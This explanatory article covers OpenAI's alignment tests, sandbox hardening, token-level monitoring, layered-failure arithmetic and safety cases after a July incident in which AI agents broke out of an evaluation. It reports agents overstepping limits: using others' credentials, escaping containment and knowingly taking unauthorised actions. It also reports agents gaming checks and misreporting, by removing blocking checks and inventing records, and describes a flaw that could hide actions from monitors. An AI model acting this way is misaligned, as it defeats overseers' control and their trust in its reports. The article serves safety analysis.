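By December, OpenAI had published system cards for GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the cards cover tests of whether agents ignore explicit refusals, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. In an OpenAI study, contrary to what most people would expect, models that often reason about how they are scored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better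 in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models, but failure rates in the tests may not match those in real use.

OpenAI also uses agents to search for misbehaviour by changing a task and watching how the model responds. These searches found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. Because the searches were designed to find misbehaviour, they show that models can do these things but do not measure how often they do.

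### Changes to training, isolation and monitoring

More of OpenAI's training graders now judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and they give credit for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building training environments in which other agents give unauthorised instructions, so that models learn to distrust them.

It is less clear whether this will work on failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an earlier case in which the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the training, added monitoring and restored limited access. thezvi objected that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem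 is "sitting on a time bomb", because the patches can hide a deeper fault. METR raised a similar issue after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause.

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its models after July. It removed many of the connections through which they might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. It then had teams of AI agents attack the remaining connections, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted under these restrictions on 1 October.

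A ban on live web access makes it harder to train agents such as Deep Research, which have to learn to browse. Stored copies of web pages can partly replace the live web, but developers must also secure the service that supplies them.

The third change is that OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. If the staff who receive a serious alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The agents' campaign in July lasted for days, so a pause after 30 minutes would have stopped most of it.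 OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

### Whether permissions must be enforced outside the model

These incidents seem to strengthen Josh Tobin's view that hard rules belong in ordinary code. In July, some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were unauthorised and then took them anyway, so a model that knows a rule doesn't necessarily follow it. In at least one case, a message from another agent was enough to make an agent disregard the rule. An agent that has no working credential for a system can't use one, whatever it decides in its reasoning.

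Enforcement also protects against honest misunderstandings. In another incident, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. Better training might have prevented this mistake. But if the agent had lacked permission to change security settings, it could not have disabled the alerts, however it read the instruction.

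The argument against relying on enforcement alone is that flaws in the software can defeat it, and a capable model with poor aims will keep looking for them. The July agents found flaws that OpenAI's engineers had missed and shared them with each other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". Developers can't isolate an agent completely either, because an agent with no files, tools or network would be safe but useless.

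A model's aims matter because they affect how often it tries to get past a limit. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. If a group of agents makes 100,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, by the same formula as for repeated prompt injections. If training makes attempts 100 times rarer, there are 1,000 of them, and the chance falls to about 1%, even though the limit itself is no stronger. Persistence is even more dangerous than this calculation shows, because a flaw usually keeps working once someone has found it.

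The reply is a good argument for training, but it doesn't justify dropping enforcement, because a model with better aims still makes mistakes and someone may still hijack it.

### When two layers fail together

Adding layers of protection can look much safer than it is. Suppose trained restraint fails in 1% of tasks, and containment would fail in 1% of tasks if an agent tested it. The chance that both fail is

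P(both fail) = P(restraint fails) × P(containment fails, given that restraint has failed)

If the two failures are independent, containment still fails in 1% of the tasks where restraint fails, so both layers fail in 0.01% of all tasks, or one in 10,000. If containment instead fails in half of the tasks where restraint fails, both fail in 0.5% of all tasks, or one in 200. That is 50 times as often, even though each layer's own failure rate is unchanged.

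The second factor can rise even if neither layer affects the other. Suppose 2% of tasks are impossible, so agents try ever riskier approaches and push hard against the sandbox:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Restraint fails | Containment fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Impossible | 2% | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| All tasks | 100% | about 1% | about 1% | about 0.32% |

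Within each row, the failures are independent. But over all tasks, both layers fail together about 32 times as often as multiplying their average failure rates would predict, and nearly all of these double failures happen on the impossible tasks. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what happened in July, when the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym and 93% of the tasks on the message board.

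The safeguards in July also failed together for a more ordinary reason. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran the evaluation without the production prompt, the automatic review of actions or the safety classifiers. The monitors weren't running either. Multiplying the separate failure rates of these layers would have been meaningless, because all of them were off.

An agent that gets past one safeguard may also be able to disable the next. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

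Similar AI models can share blind spots, so a model that monitors an agent may approve the agent's mistakes. The same problem limits voting among samples of one model. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, which makes shared blind spots more important.

Developers can make layers more independent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes two of OpenAI's suggestions. One is to store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, so that an agent that has broken out can't erase the evidence. The other is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders used in training. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could earn a higher score by leaving that reasoning out. Training would then improve the model's measured behaviour while weakening the monitor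 that relies on that reasoning.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

A safety case is one way to judge whether the layers are good enough together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together.

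According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This addresses a weakness that neither better weights nor a better sandbox would have fixed in July, when the evaluations continued even though staff had seen warning signs.

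The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover a model's use inside or outside the company. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, not a training run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By mid-November, it said it had introduced safety cases.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method can simply move from one field to the other. A safety case starts with a boundary around the system and usually assumes particular operating conditions and intended use. He argues that these steps quickly run into unsolved scientific problems when the system is a highly capable AI. In the July incident, for example, the agents used both Hugging Face and the service that supplied the sandbox's software. A safety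 case for the sandbox might reasonably have treated Hugging Face as irrelevant and the software service as part of the surroundings.

Outsiders are also demanding more evidence. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during model development. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That count is an allegation, but OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

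OpenAI has also given four independent groups access to its models and systems. Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether tests can provoke such behaviour. It will also assess whether the behaviour has occurred in internal use and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

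thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged access equal to that of employees, and that these terms fall short of it. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The four assignments also concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None is mainly about containment, so the evidence that OpenAI's layers fail independently will still have to come largely from OpenAI.
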